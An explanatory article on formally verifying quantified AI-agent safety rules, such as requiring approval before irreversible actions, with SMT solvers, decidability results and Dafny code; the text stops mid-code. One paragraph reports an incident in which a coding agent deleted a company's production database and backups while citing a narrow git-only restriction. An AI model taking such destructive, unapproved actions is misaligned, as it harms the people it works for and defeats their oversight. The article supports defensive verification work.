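# Automated verification of quantified properties in AI safety specifications

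## Rules about every case, and the tools that check them

Automated verification uses software to prove that a system meets a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Many AI safety specifications are quantified, which means that they cover every case of some kind, such as every action an agent takes, every input to a network or every person a decision affects, or that they require something to exist, such as a human's approval. Two kinds of tool can prove some of these statements without a person writing out each step. SMT solvers are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Verification languages, such as Dafny, are programming languages that use such a solver to do much of a correctness proof.

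### The approval rule

A safety specification might require that an approval for an object come before every irreversible action on that object. Companies and benchmark designers already write similar rules in plain English. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service agents, requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit "yes" from the user before making it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, asks the assistant to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and to agree with the user on when it must pause for approval. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) state the approval rule in almost the same words as an example of what a monitor for AI agents has to check.

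A formal version needs something definite to be about. A log will do: the numbered list of events in one run of the agent. Two predicates are then enough. A predicate is a statement with open places, true or false once someone fills the places in. Irreversible(i, o) is true when the event at position i is an irreversible action on object o. Approval(j, o) is true when the event at position j is an approval for o. The rule becomes:

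∀i ∀o ( Irreversible(i, o) → ∃j ( j < i ∧ Approval(j, o) ) )

The symbols ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") are quantifiers, the arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". The formula means that for every position i and every object o, if event i is an irreversible action on o, then there is an earlier position j holding an approval for o. First-order logic, also called predicate logic, is the logic with predicates, functions and quantifiers over individual things.

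An airline conversation in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) shows how the formula's variables get their values. The user asks to cancel a flight and gives the reservation number 3RK2T9. The agent asks for a "yes", and at step 8 the user tells it to go ahead and cancel 3RK2T9. If i is the position of the cancellation that follows and o is the reservation, then j = 8 satisfies the formula. If the user had said yes to a different reservation instead, no j would satisfy it.

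The order of the quantifiers matters. If ∃j came first, the formula would require a single event that precedes all the irreversible actions and approves every object they touch. English sentences such as "all deletions need an approval" often leave the order ambiguous, but a formula must specify it.

### One run and every run

Anyone with a finished log can check the formula against it by going through the positions. Kekatos and colleagues do this with MonPoly, a program that reads a log and reports each point where a rule fails. One of their logs comes from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks on agents. The log contains four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation of a deletion, and the deletion. MonPoly reports no violation because the confirmation comes before the deletion. Another log contains a data export but no approval, and MonPoly reports a violation of the matching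 rule for exports.

Each verdict concerns one run that has already happened. Each test also checks only one run. An agent that makes ten calls, each to one of twenty tools, has about ten trillion possible sequences of calls, even ignoring their arguments, and it may make more than ten calls. A proof about the program that controls the agent can cover all of these sequences, including the ones nobody thought to test.

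An interpretation specifies everything that a formula leaves open. For the approval rule, an interpretation is a particular log, with its actions and approvals. A formula is satisfiable if at least one interpretation makes it true, and valid if every interpretation does. The approval rule is satisfiable, since the STAC log with the confirmed deletion obeys it, but it is not valid, since other logs break it. It should not be valid, because a rule that held in every conceivable log would forbid nothing. A verifier tries to show that the conditional statement "if the program can produce a log, then the log obeys the rule" is valid.

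### What the solvers do

The simplest solvers, SAT solvers, work in propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" and has no quantifiers. Given a formula, a SAT solver returns "sat" and an assignment of true and false values that makes the formula true, or "unsat" if no such assignment exists.

*Introduction to SMT*, a set of lecture slides by Müller and Matheja, uses a small seating problem as an example. Alice, Bob and Charlie have three chairs in a row. Alice will not sit next to Charlie or take the leftmost chair, and Bob must not sit to the right of Charlie. Nine true-or-false variables, one for each pairing of a person with a chair, turn this into a propositional formula. Alice and Charlie must take the two ends, so Bob is in the middle. Alice refuses the left end, so Charlie has it, which puts Bob to Charlie's right. No seating meets every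 condition, so the solver reports "unsat". Without the condition on Bob, it would return the seating Charlie, Bob, Alice as its witness. In the worst case, every known method takes time exponential in the length of the formula, but according to Müller and Matheja, modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables.

A solver built to find solutions can also prove things, by way of negation. A statement is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable: if nothing makes the negation true, there is no exception anywhere. So to prove a claim, one gives the solver the *opposite* of the claim and hopes for unsat. If the solver answers sat instead, its witness is a counterexample. The negation of the approval rule is

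∃i ∃o ( Irreversible(i, o) ∧ ∀j ( j < i → ¬Approval(j, o) ) )

or in words, somewhere in the log there is an irreversible action on an object for which no approval came earlier (¬ means "not"). To this one adds a description of the program. Suppose the program keeps a table of approved objects, carries out an irreversible action only on objects in the table, and enters an object in the table only when an approval for it arrives. A violating log would need an object that was in the table, or the program would have refused the action, and that nobody had approved, or the rule would hold. But only an earlier approval can have put the object there. The requirements clash and the answer is unsat, so the rule holds in every log that this program can produce.

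Suppose the programmer mistakenly records only that the user has approved something. The negation then has a solution, for example a log with an approval for file A at step 1 and the deletion of file B at step 2. Tests that involve one file at a time would never find this error. The mistake is plausible, since Kekatos and colleagues deliberately drop the arguments of the calls in the general-purpose version of their rules, so that an approval of anything in a STAC chain counts for whatever the agent does later in that chain. They bind permissions to particular objects only in more specific rules.

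Propositional logic is soon insufficient for describing programs, because they contain numbers, lists and records. De Moura and Bjørner explain in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that a formula about such things needs a supporting theory, a set of axioms that fixes how certain symbols behave, to capture its meaning. Müller and Matheja show an arithmetic formula that has a solution when "+" means addition but none when "+" means "the larger of the two". Barrett and Tinelli (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define the SMT problem as determining whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to some theory.

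The airline rules show which solver theories an AI specification uses. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, takes limits of five passengers and three gift cards per reservation from the airline's policy, and both limits can be expressed in arithmetic. The same policy requires that a payment method already be in the user's profile, which the theory of arrays can express as a lookup in a stored collection. A log event is a record of its kind, object and time, and solvers have a theory of data types for records. No theory defines "irreversible", so the solver treats it as an uninterpreted predicate, constrained only by the axioms the user supplies. If those axioms omit the fact that emptying the trash is irreversible, the solver can treat it as reversible.

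In the most common design, which Barrett and Tinelli call the lazy approach, a SAT solver works with one or more theory solvers. Suppose a program accepts a booking only if n ≤ 5, where n is the number of passengers. To prove that it never accepts six or more, the solvers check the negated claim, "n ≤ 5 and n ≥ 6". The SAT solver treats the two inequalities as unrelated true-or-false variables and tries making both true. The arithmetic solver finds that no number satisfies both and reports the conflict. The SAT solver adds this as a constraint and has no assignments left to try, so the result is unsat. Real formulas take many thousands of rounds of this exchange. Some theories are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every formula in them, and an SMT solver may then run forever or return a third answer, "unknown".

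Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that uses these solvers. The programmer writes ordinary code along with a specification of what must be true before a procedure runs, what will be true afterwards, and what stays true throughout a loop. Specifications may contain quantifiers, including ones over infinitely many things. The verifier runs as part of the compiler and turns the code and specification into formulas, called verification conditions, for an SMT solver. If the specification of a deletion procedure requires the object to be in the approved set, the verifier reports an error at any call where it cannot prove this, much as other compilers report text used where a number is required. Once the verifier has completed the proofs, the compiler can translate the program into C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python.

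### What a rule can range over

The quantifiers in the approval rule range over log positions and objects, but rules about agents often range over other things too. OpenAI requires every "scope of autonomy", the record of what an assistant may do on a task, to include a timer after which the assistant stops, which is again a "for all" followed by a "there exists". It also requires all of an assistant's sub-agents, and their sub-agents in turn, to keep to the same scope.

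For a neural network, the quantifier usually ranges over inputs. A typical specification takes one image and requires the network to give the same label to every image that differs from it only slightly. If each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image may stay the same or move one shade up or down, the rule covers 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits.

Rules about people are the hardest to state precisely. OpenAI asks for approaches that disrupt both users and non-users as little as possible, but no program has a list of the non-users. Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful" in a constitution written mainly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. It is easy to quantify over people and write Harm(a, p) for "action a harms person p", but the predicate is as vague as the English word.

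### Rules that hold because nothing falls under them

A "for all" statement is true when there is nothing for it to apply to. Here is a complete log:

1. search the database
2. read file A

The approval rule is true of this log because the log contains no irreversible action that could lack an approval. Logicians call this vacuous truth. It is harmless here, and an agent that never does anything would also pass. Vacuous truth becomes a problem when the rule's predicate misses the cases that matter. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 136 of the 483 STAC attacks, the final harmful step, such as changing a spam filter or altering a calendar entry, belonged to none of their five classes of risky action, so no rule fired on it.

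"There exists", by contrast, is false over an empty collection, so the approval rule becomes a total ban where a log has no place for approvals. The same researchers found this problem in AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks on agents, in which the user speaks only once, at the start. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined contains an explicit approval.

An April 2026 incident shows what a narrow predicate might look like in practice. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company PocketOS's production database and its backups. When the company confronted it, the agent replied that its instructions forbade destructive or irreversible *git* commands (git is a program that manages versions of code) unless the user explicitly asked for them. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints the reply. The deletion was a call to a cloud provider, not a git command.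 An agent's account of itself is weak evidence about why it acted. But if the instruction was worded that way, a verifier could have proved that a faithful formal version of it held throughout the deletion.

### Three questions about any formal rule

It is easy to run together three things that one may want to know about a rule.

- **Can it be stated?** For the approval rule the answer is yes, in one line, given the two predicates.
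- **Can a machine prove it?** That depends on the program, on the theories involved and on how the solver copes with the quantifiers.
- **Does the formula match what people meant?** No solver can answer this, because the solver has only the formula.

The approval rule has difficulties of the last kind. As written, an approval never expires and covers any number of later actions on the same object, which some people would want and others would find alarming. Kekatos and colleagues also write a stricter rule for data exports, under which consent lapses after 24 hours. The airline policy leaves choices open as well. Its confirmation clause lists in brackets the kinds of change it covers: bookings, flight changes, baggage, cabin class and passenger details. *NOMOS* attaches the clause to six tools, but two of them, the one that cancels a reservation and the one that sends a travel certificate,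 match nothing on that list. Guarding them is a sensible reading of the policy, but a proof that the guard works would not be evidence that the airline intended it.

Results in logic establish what predicate logic can express and what a machine can decide. Worked proofs, proofs about AI systems and the record of deployed software are evidence of what solvers can do in practice. In controlled experiments, researchers have tested formal rules on working agents and measured how well language models write rules and proofs. The most direct evidence on whether a formula captures what people meant comes from attempts to write ethical principles in logic.

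## What predicate logic can say and what a machine can decide

The approval rule takes one line of predicate logic. For a log of known length, one can also state it in propositional logic by writing out every case, which is called grounding. Each "for all" becomes a list of instances joined by "and", and each "there exists" becomes a list joined by "or".

### Writing out every case

Take a log with three entries and a single object. Let I₁ mean that entry 1 is an irreversible action on the object, let A₁ mean that entry 1 is an approval for it, and so on for entries 2 and 3. The approval rule becomes three conditions (∨ means "or"):

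- ¬I₁
- I₂ → A₁
- I₃ → (A₁ ∨ A₂)

Entry 1 cannot be an irreversible action, because no approval can come before it. Of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of true and false for the six variables, 22 satisfy the rule.

These conditions involve three pairs of an action and a possible earlier approval. A log with n entries has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 entries and close to ten million with 20 objects. A SAT solver can handle a number that large, but a better encoding makes it much smaller. If Sᵢ means that an approval has arrived by entry i, each entry needs only two short conditions. One updates Sᵢ from the previous entry, and the other forbids an irreversible action at entry i if Sᵢ₋₁ is false.

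The length of the log is a more serious obstacle. The grounding for three entries has no variables for entry 4. Any propositional formula is finite, so its variables cover entries only up to some entry k. Suppose two logs both begin with k harmless searches, but one stops there and the other continues with an unapproved deletion. The formula has the same truth value for both logs, although only the first obeys the rule. So no single propositional formula expresses the approval rule for logs of every length.

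A machine can often decide a quantified property by checking a finite number of cases. A finished run has a fixed length, so a monitor can check it completely. Many rule sets are finite too. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* (2026), a preprint on safety rules for clinical AI, encodes a published guideline for feverish infants aged 8 to 60 days. With 53 possible ages and five yes-or-no findings, there are 53 × 32 = 1,696 cases. An SMT solver proved that a faithful encoding never sends home an infant who has one of the high-risk findings. When the encoding left out one blood count, the solver returned a counterexample in which the faulty rules would send home a 22-day-old with a high count.

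The solver found all 612 violations in the preprint's main benchmark of 832 small rule sets and raised no false alarms, taking an average of 3 milliseconds per rule set. Running a thousand random tests on each rule set missed 43 of the violations. Because the benchmark is synthetic, these figures can't be used to estimate how often real clinical rules contain errors, but they do show how easy checking becomes when everything is finite.

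Grounding can even cover runs of every length if the program has finitely many states. A table that records whether each of ten objects has an approval has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contents. If the program has no other memory, every reachable state is at most 1,023 steps from the start, because a shortest route never visits the same state twice. Checking every run up to that length is therefore enough. This argument fails if the number of objects has no limit.

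### Classes that a machine can decide

A class of formulas is decidable if some procedure gives the right answer for every formula in the class after finitely many steps. Propositional logic is decidable because a procedure can try every combination of true and false for a formula's variables. The search always ends, though it may take a very long time.

Bernays and Schönfinkel found a decidable class that does have quantifiers. In this class all the "there exists" quantifiers come before all the "for all" quantifiers, and there are no functions. "One supervisor has approved every deleted object" is an example:

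∃s ∀o ( Deleted(o) → ApprovedBy(o, s) )

Suppose a solver has to check whether this is compatible with two further facts: the agent deleted file A, and nobody approved file A. The solver names the supervisor s₀ and replaces each "for all" statement with its instances for s₀ and A. One instance is "if the agent deleted A, then s₀ approved A", and another is "s₀ did not approve A". Since the agent deleted A, the first instance implies that s₀ approved A. This contradicts the second, so the solver reports unsat.

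Two names are enough here, however large the company is. If the requirements held in some large company, they would still hold if everyone and everything except s₀ and A were removed, because a "for all" that is true of a whole collection is true of any part of it. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) explains that, in general, a formula of this class that has any solution has a finite one, no larger than the number of its "there exists" quantifiers and constants together. Grounding over a few names therefore settles the question for collections of every size, which it could not do for the log.

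The number of instances can still be enormous, since ten "for all" variables and ten names produce 10¹⁰. Piskac, de Moura and Bjørner (2008) point out that the grounded formula is exponentially larger than the original and that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no procedure can solve every case in polynomial time.

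Linear integer arithmetic has whole numbers, addition and comparison, but it cannot multiply one variable by another. Its quantifiers may come in any order. Here is the statement that vouchers worth 3 and 5 dollars can make up every whole-dollar amount from 8 upwards:

∀y ( y ≥ 8 → ∃a ∃b ( a ≥ 0 ∧ b ≥ 0 ∧ y = 3a + 5b ) )

The term 3a is short for a + a + a. The statement covers infinitely many amounts, yet a machine can decide it. Mojżesz Presburger found the method in his master's thesis and published it in 1929. It removes the quantifiers one at a time, replacing each quantified formula by an equivalent one without the quantifier. Consider

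∃z ( y < 2z ∧ 2z < y + 2 )

If z may be any real number, z = (y + 1)/2 always works, so the formula reduces to "true". If z must be an integer, 2z can only be y + 1, so the formula means that y is odd. Linear inequalities alone cannot express that. According to Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, this is why Presburger added conditions of the form "2 divides y + 1".

The best possible procedure for all of linear integer arithmetic takes triply exponential time in the worst case, about 2^(2^(2^n)). Haase notes that such running times arise only from formulas with an unlimited number of switches between "for all" and "there exists", and that few applications need those. Deciding formulas with only "there exists" is NP-complete, like SAT. Running time also depends on the choice of procedure. On small versions of the voucher problem, a simple program based on finite automata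 ran orders of magnitude faster than quantifier elimination in Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

Multiplying variables makes integer arithmetic undecidable, but Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic remains decidable with multiplication. For example, the formula ∀x (x² + bx + c > 0) over the real numbers reduces to b² < 4c, which has no quantifier.

### The whole of first-order logic

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a single procedure that would decide whether any given first-order formula is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that there is none.

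Turing's argument, in modern terms, starts by supposing that a procedure could tell whether any program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such procedure exists. For any program, one can also write a first-order formula stating that, given the program's starting state and steps, it reaches a stopped state. This formula is valid exactly when the program stops. A procedure that decided validity would therefore also decide which programs stop, so it cannot exist either.

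A machine can still confirm that a valid first-order formula is valid. Kurt Gödel had proved that every such formula has a finite proof, so a machine that generates all possible proofs, shortest first, will eventually find one. If the formula is not valid, the search may never end, and someone who has waited a year without a result cannot tell whether the formula is valid. Logicians therefore call validity semi-decidable.

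Logs are always finite, which reverses the problem. A machine can generate every finite log, shortest first, and test each one, so it will find a violation if one exists. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure decides whether a first-order formula is true in all finite interpretations. Therefore, no proof method can establish every claim that holds in all of them.

### Arithmetic with one unknown predicate

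A verifier usually needs predicates and arithmetic together. For example, a rule that an approval must come at most 24 entries before the action adds numbers to log positions and uses the predicate Approval, whose truth at each position depends on the log. Linear integer arithmetic is decidable on its own but becomes undecidable when one uninterpreted predicate is added.

*The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (Horbach, Voigt and Weidenbach, 2017) proves the result in its title by encoding a simple computer's run in a predicate P. A predicate on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on can be read as an infinite row of bits, where bit n is 1 if P(n) is true. The computer has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, and can only add one to a counter, subtract one, test for zero, jump and halt. Given enough time, such a machine can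 compute anything that an ordinary computer can. Each state of the machine takes up one stretch of the row, which begins with the marker 001011 and contains three runs of 1s that record the current instruction and the two counters. A stretch that begins at position x ends where the next one begins, at 4x, which can be written using only addition as x + x + x + x. Formulas with only addition, P and "for all" can therefore force each stretch to be the correct successor of the one before. A last formula requires that the machine never reach its halt instruction. The formulas have a solution together exactly when the machine runs forever, and no procedure can decide that for every machine.

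If formulas use only "for all", a program can still find every contradiction eventually. Once they may also contain a "there exists" inside a "for all", no program can. Horbach and colleagues need only one such formula to show this, which requires that after every point x there is a later point y at which the machine is back at its first instruction. *Presburger arithmetic with unary predicates is Π11 complete* (Halpern, 1991) proves the general result that a single predicate with one argument already makes the problem as hard as it is with more predicates. Π¹₁-complete problems are far harder than the halting problem, and as a result linear integer arithmetic with a free predicate, unlike pure first-order logic, has no complete proof method. Whatever axioms and rules one chooses, if a machine can check the proofs and they prove only truths, some valid formula has no proof.

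These results concern whole classes of formulas, but the particular formula a verifier needs may be easy. Narrower mixtures are also decidable. *Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey with Simple Bounds is NEXPTIME-complete* (Voigt and Weidenbach, 2015) shows that adding simple bounds, such as a limit of five passengers, makes the class with "there exists" first no harder to decide. SMT solvers also accept the richer mixtures, but they choose instances of each "for all" by rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to find an answer.

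### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

In the approval rule, "there exists" comes after "for all", so the approval may differ with the action and the object. The solver cannot give it one fixed name, as it did with the supervisor, and needs a function f that picks an approval for each action:

∀i ∀o ( Irreversible(i, o) → f(i, o) < i ∧ Approval(f(i, o), o) )

Logicians call f a Skolem function, after Thoralf Skolem. In the airline conversation, f maps the cancellation of reservation 3RK2T9 to 8, the step at which the user gave the go-ahead.

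The class that Bernays and Schönfinkel studied has no functions, because functions can generate infinitely many names. If i is a position, so are f(i, o), f(f(i, o), o), and so on, and grounding over all these names never finishes. A stricter rule, that every approval needs an earlier approval, can keep a solver running forever in this way. No real log could contain an approval under this rule, because the earliest one would have nothing before it. But if the solver's only axioms about positions are those of an ordering, it can keep deriving earlier approvals and will never reach a contradiction, because an endless backward sequence of approvals satisfies all the axioms.

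The order of the quantifiers also depends on whether the rule is to be proved or assumed. To prove the approval rule, a solver works with its negation, in which "there exists" comes first, so no function is needed. The problem arises when the rule is assumed, as proofs about programs often require. To show that a program never breaks the rule, a verifier typically assumes that the log so far obeys it and then proves that the log still obeys it after one more entry.

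Padon and colleagues use a simple test for whether the functions could make a formula undecidable. Each "there exists" inside a "for all" adds an arrow from the kind of thing under "for all" to the kind under "there exists". Each function also adds arrows from the kinds of thing it takes to the kind it returns. If the arrows form no loop, only finitely many names can arise, and the formula is decidable. The approval rule has an arrow from positions to positions, which is a loop. Treating actions, approvals and times as different kinds of thing removes the loop, because the arrows then run only from actions and objects to approvals, and from actions and approvals to times. A loop returns if the specification also requires every approval to refer to some proposed action, because that adds an arrow from approvals to actions.

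They also remove some of the "there exists" quantifiers by storing the answer. For the approval rule, the answer is stored in a table of approved objects, where Approved(o) is true once an approval for o has arrived. The rule then becomes a plain "for all" statement that Approved(o) is true whenever the program acts irreversibly on o. A person has to think of the stored relation, and the tool then checks that it can soundly replace the original formula. With these methods, Padon and colleagues proved the safety of Paxos, a family of protocols by which unreliable computers agree on a single value, and of several variants, with every formula inside the decidable class. They supplied the invariants themselves, and the proofs cover the protocols' designs but not their running code.

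### Chains of permission

Some rules cannot be written as a first-order formula. Suppose that Delegates(x, y) means that agent x passes its permission directly to agent y. A short formula can express that y has x's permission through one intermediary: there is a z such that x delegates to z and z delegates to y. Longer chains need longer formulas, and a chain of unspecified length would need an infinitely long "or", which first-order logic does not allow. Chains of this kind arise in OpenAI's requirement that an assistant's sub-agents, and their sub-agents in turn, keep to the same scope.

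No first-order formula R(a, b) can mean exactly that a chain of delegations leads from a to b. Suppose one could. Add to it the statements "a is not b", "no chain of one step leads from a to b", "no chain of two steps leads from a to b", and so on for every length. Together these are contradictory. A first-order proof is finite, so it can derive the contradiction from only finitely many of the statements, say those for chains of up to 50 steps. But those are consistent with R(a, b), because the chain might have 51 steps. There is no such formula for finite groups of agents either, though the proof is harder.

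A recursive definition comes close:

Reach(u, v) ↔ u = v ∨ ∃w ( Delegates(u, w) ∧ Reach(w, v) )

Permission reaches v from u, written Reach(u, v), exactly when u and v are the same agent or u delegates to some w from which permission reaches v. *Simulating reachability using first-order logic* (Lev-Ami, Immerman and colleagues, 2009) studies the same problem for chains of pointers in computer memory and shows that this axiom fixes the meaning of Reach in every finite network without loops. It does not fix the meaning in networks with loops. Suppose that agents A and B delegate only to each other, and that C is a third agent. No permission gets from A to C, but the axiom still holds if Reach(A, C) and Reach(B, C) are both true, because A reaches C through B and B reaches C through A. A solver with only this axiom can therefore never prove that permission does not reach C from A, and safety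 rules usually need negative facts of this kind.

The proof needs induction. If the starting agent has some property, and every agent with the property delegates only to others that have it, then every agent the permission reaches has the property. Here the property is "is A or B". A has it, and A and B delegate only to agents that have it. C lacks it, so the permission never reaches C. A person or a program has to find the right property, though, and in a large system that can take most of the effort. A formula that quantified over all properties would define reachability in one line, but it would belong to higher-order logic, which some researchers use for ethical theories.

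The method is incomplete even with induction. Lev-Ami and colleagues prove that no list of axioms that a machine could generate captures every truth about reachability, and earlier researchers had found that adding reachability makes even some simple decidable classes undecidable. Still, *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions* explains that a prover using a loosely defined stand-in for reachability may fail to prove a true claim but will never prove a false one.

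On the small programs that Lev-Ami and colleagues tried, the recursive axiom and induction were enough to prove every property they wanted. Their prover, SPASS, worked faster with ready-made consequences of induction, such as the principle that if no single link leads out of a group, no chain of links does. One of the programs was the marking phase of a garbage collector, which has to find every piece of memory that a running program can still reach. Others had reported that this example was too hard for ESC/Java, an earlier checker for Java programs. The proofs relied on loop invariants written by hand.

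## How Dafny turns a quantified rule into something to prove

A Dafny programmer writes the code, the rule it has to obey, and the loop invariants by hand, and leaves as much of the proof as possible to the solver. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) places this "auto-active" style between fully automatic checking and interactive theorem proving, in which a person spells out the argument. The approval rule needs only a short program.

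### The program and its contract

```dafny
datatype Event = Irreversible(obj: int) | Approval(obj: int) | Other

predicate Safe(log: seq<Event>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |log| && log[i].Irreversible? ==>
    exists j :: 0 <= j < i && log[j] == Approval(log[i].obj)
}

method Act(log: seq<Event>, o: int) returns (newLog: seq<Event>)
  requires Safe(log)
  ensures Safe(newLog)
  ensures newLog == if Approval(o) in log
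                    then log + [Irreversible(o)] else log
{
  var k := 0;
  while k < |log| && log[k] != Approval(o)
    invariant 0 <= k <= |log|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> log[j] != Approval(o)
  {
    k := k + 1;
  }
  if k < |log| {
    newLog := log + [Irreversible(o)];
  } else {
    newLog := log;
  }
}
```

An event is an irreversible action on a numbered object, an approval for one, or anything else. A log is a finite sequence of events, |log| is its length, and log[i] is the entry at position i, counting from 0. The test log[i].Irreversible? is true when that entry is an irreversible action. Safe, the approval rule, has no separate "for all" over objects because each event carries its own object, log[i].obj.

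Act searches the log for an approval of object o. If it finds one, it adds the irreversible action to the log to represent carrying it out. Otherwise it returns the log unchanged.

The "requires" line is a precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which the method must guarantee when it returns. Together they form the method's contract. The Hoare triple {P} s {Q} means that if P is true before the code s runs, Q is true afterwards. Dafny checks each method separately, and when it checks code that calls Act, it uses Act's contract and ignores its body.

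Safe(newLog) would be a poor contract by itself, because a method that always returned an empty log would satisfy it vacuously. The other postcondition rules this out by specifying exactly what the new log contains.

A log can have any length, so the verifier can't follow the loop one pass at a time. It relies on loop invariants, properties that are true when the loop starts and every pass preserves. Here, the invariants are that k stays in the range from 0 to |log| and that no entry before position k is an approval for o. Proving the approval rule requires only the first. The second shows that Act never refuses wrongly, because if the search reaches the end of the log, the log contains no approval for o.

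### Working backwards from the postcondition

The weakest precondition of a statement is the least demanding condition under which the statement is sure to finish with a given postcondition true. For an assignment, one finds it by substitution: wherever the postcondition mentions the variable, put the expression that the program assigns to it. For the line that adds the action, this gives

wp( newLog := log + [Irreversible(o)], Safe(newLog) ) = Safe(log + [Irreversible(o)])

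The new log is safe after the assignment exactly when the old log with one more entry is safe before it.

An "if" statement produces one condition for each branch. *Lecture 25*, a set of course notes on Dafny, works through a method that is supposed to triple any whole number q above 3. It returns 12 if q is less than 5, and otherwise adds q to 2q. The complete formula to prove is

3 < q → ( (q < 5 → 12 = 3q) ∧ (q ≥ 5 → 2q + q = 3q) )

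It is valid because 4 is the only whole number between 3 and 5.

A loop's invariants must hold on entry, each pass must preserve them, and once the loop ends they must imply whatever the rest of the method needs. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) sets out these three conditions for a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. In Act, k starts at 0, so no earlier entries exist and the invariant about them is vacuously true. To check that a pass preserves the invariant, Dafny substitutes k + 1 for k, which gives the condition that no entry up to and including position k is an approval for o. The old invariant covers the entries before k, and the loop's test covers entry k. Dafny must also prove that the loop ends, and it can usually guess a quantity that shrinks on every pass, here |log| − k.

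After the loop, the branch that acts has this verification condition, leaving out the invariant that it does not use:

Safe(log) ∧ 0 ≤ k ≤ |log| ∧ ¬( k < |log| ∧ log[k] ≠ Approval(o) ) ∧ k < |log| → Safe(log + [Irreversible(o)])

The left side collects what is true at that point: the precondition holds, k is within its range, the loop has stopped, and the "if" test succeeded. Together, these facts mean that the log is safe and entry k is an approval for o.

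To build this formula, Dafny first translates the program into Boogie, a simpler language designed for verification, as Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) explain in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*. Boogie computes the weakest preconditions and sends the resulting conditions to the solver Z3 in first-order logic, along with axioms about sequences, for example that adding an entry at the end leaves the earlier entries where they were.

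Z3 receives the negation and searches for a solution. A solution would need a safe log with an approval for o at position k, and a position i in the longer log where an irreversible action has no earlier approval. If i is an old position, the old log already had an approval before it, and that approval has not moved. If i is the new last position, the approval at k comes before it. So no such i exists, and the correct answer is unsat.

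### Helping the solver with a lemma

Z3 may not find this argument unaided, because nothing in the formula prompts it to look up the old approval's position in the new log. The programmer can supply the step as a lemma, a statement with its own proof:

```dafny
lemma AppendIsSafe(log: seq<Event>, o: int)
  requires Safe(log) && Approval(o) in log
  ensures Safe(log + [Irreversible(o)])
{
  var longer := log + [Irreversible(o)];
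  forall i | 0 <= i < |longer| && longer[i].Irreversible?
    ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < i && longer[j] == Approval(longer[i].obj)
  {
    var j :| 0 <= j < |log| && j < i && log[j] == Approval(longer[i].obj);
    assert longer[j] == log[j];
  }
}
```

For each irreversible action in the longer log, the proof picks a position `j` in the old log that holds the matching approval. The symbol `:|` means "choose a value such that", and Dafny must first prove that such a value exists. Dafny then checks the assertion that the longer log has the same entry at `j`.

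The programmer calls the lemma in Act, just before the line that adds the action. At the call, Dafny proves the lemma's precondition and then assumes its postcondition, which is the weakest precondition of the next line. A lemma is written like a method but exists only for the proof, and the compiler leaves it out of the compiled program.

### Removing the check

Suppose a programmer deletes the search and the "if", so that Act always adds the action. The verification condition for the approval rule shrinks to

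Safe(log) → Safe(log + [Irreversible(o)])

The empty log is a counterexample. It is safe, but adding an irreversible action produces a log with one unapproved action. Dafny therefore reports that the postcondition might not hold.

The message is worded cautiously because it also appears when a formula is valid but Z3 fails to prove it. Dafny can print a counterexample, but the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual* warns that it may not be a real violation and recommends treating it as a hint. To track down a failure, the manual suggests copying the failing condition to just before the previous statement, adjusting it by substitution, and repeating until the mistake is obvious. This amounts to computing weakest preconditions by hand.

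### Purging old entries

Long-running software usually trims its logs. This method drops the first n entries:

```dafny
method Purge(log: seq<Event>, n: nat) returns (newLog: seq<Event>)
  requires Safe(log) && n <= |log|
  ensures Safe(newLog)
{
  newLog := log[n..];
}
```

Although the method performs no action, Dafny has to prove that Safe(log) implies Safe(log[n..]) for every n up to the length of the log. The implication fails for a log with an approval for object 7 followed by an irreversible action on object 7, because with n = 1 the purge removes the approval and keeps the action.

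A tester would probably have missed this. Reasonable tests would check that the log gets shorter, that recent entries survive, and that Act still refuses an object nobody has approved, and all of them would pass. To expose the fault, a test has to cut the log between an approval and its action and check the whole rule on what remains. If a log of 1,000 entries contains a single action, directly after its approval, only one of the 1,001 possible cuts separates them. Donaldson repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In the verification condition, n is a variable, so one formula covers every cut.

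The action on object 7 had an approval when it happened, so the failed proof does not mean that anyone lost a file without agreeing to it. The proof fails because the purge destroyed the record of that approval, and Safe is a rule about the record. People care whether an action had an approval when it happened, so the specification needs a record that nobody purges.

Dafny allows this without using extra memory through ghost variables, which exist only in the proof. In the next version, the program keeps its trimmed log, and a ghost variable holds the full history.

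```dafny
class Agent {
  var log: seq<Event>
  ghost var history: seq<Event>

  ghost predicate Valid()
    reads this
  {
    Safe(history) && forall e :: e in log ==> e in history
  }

  method Purge(n: nat)
    requires Valid() && n <= |log|
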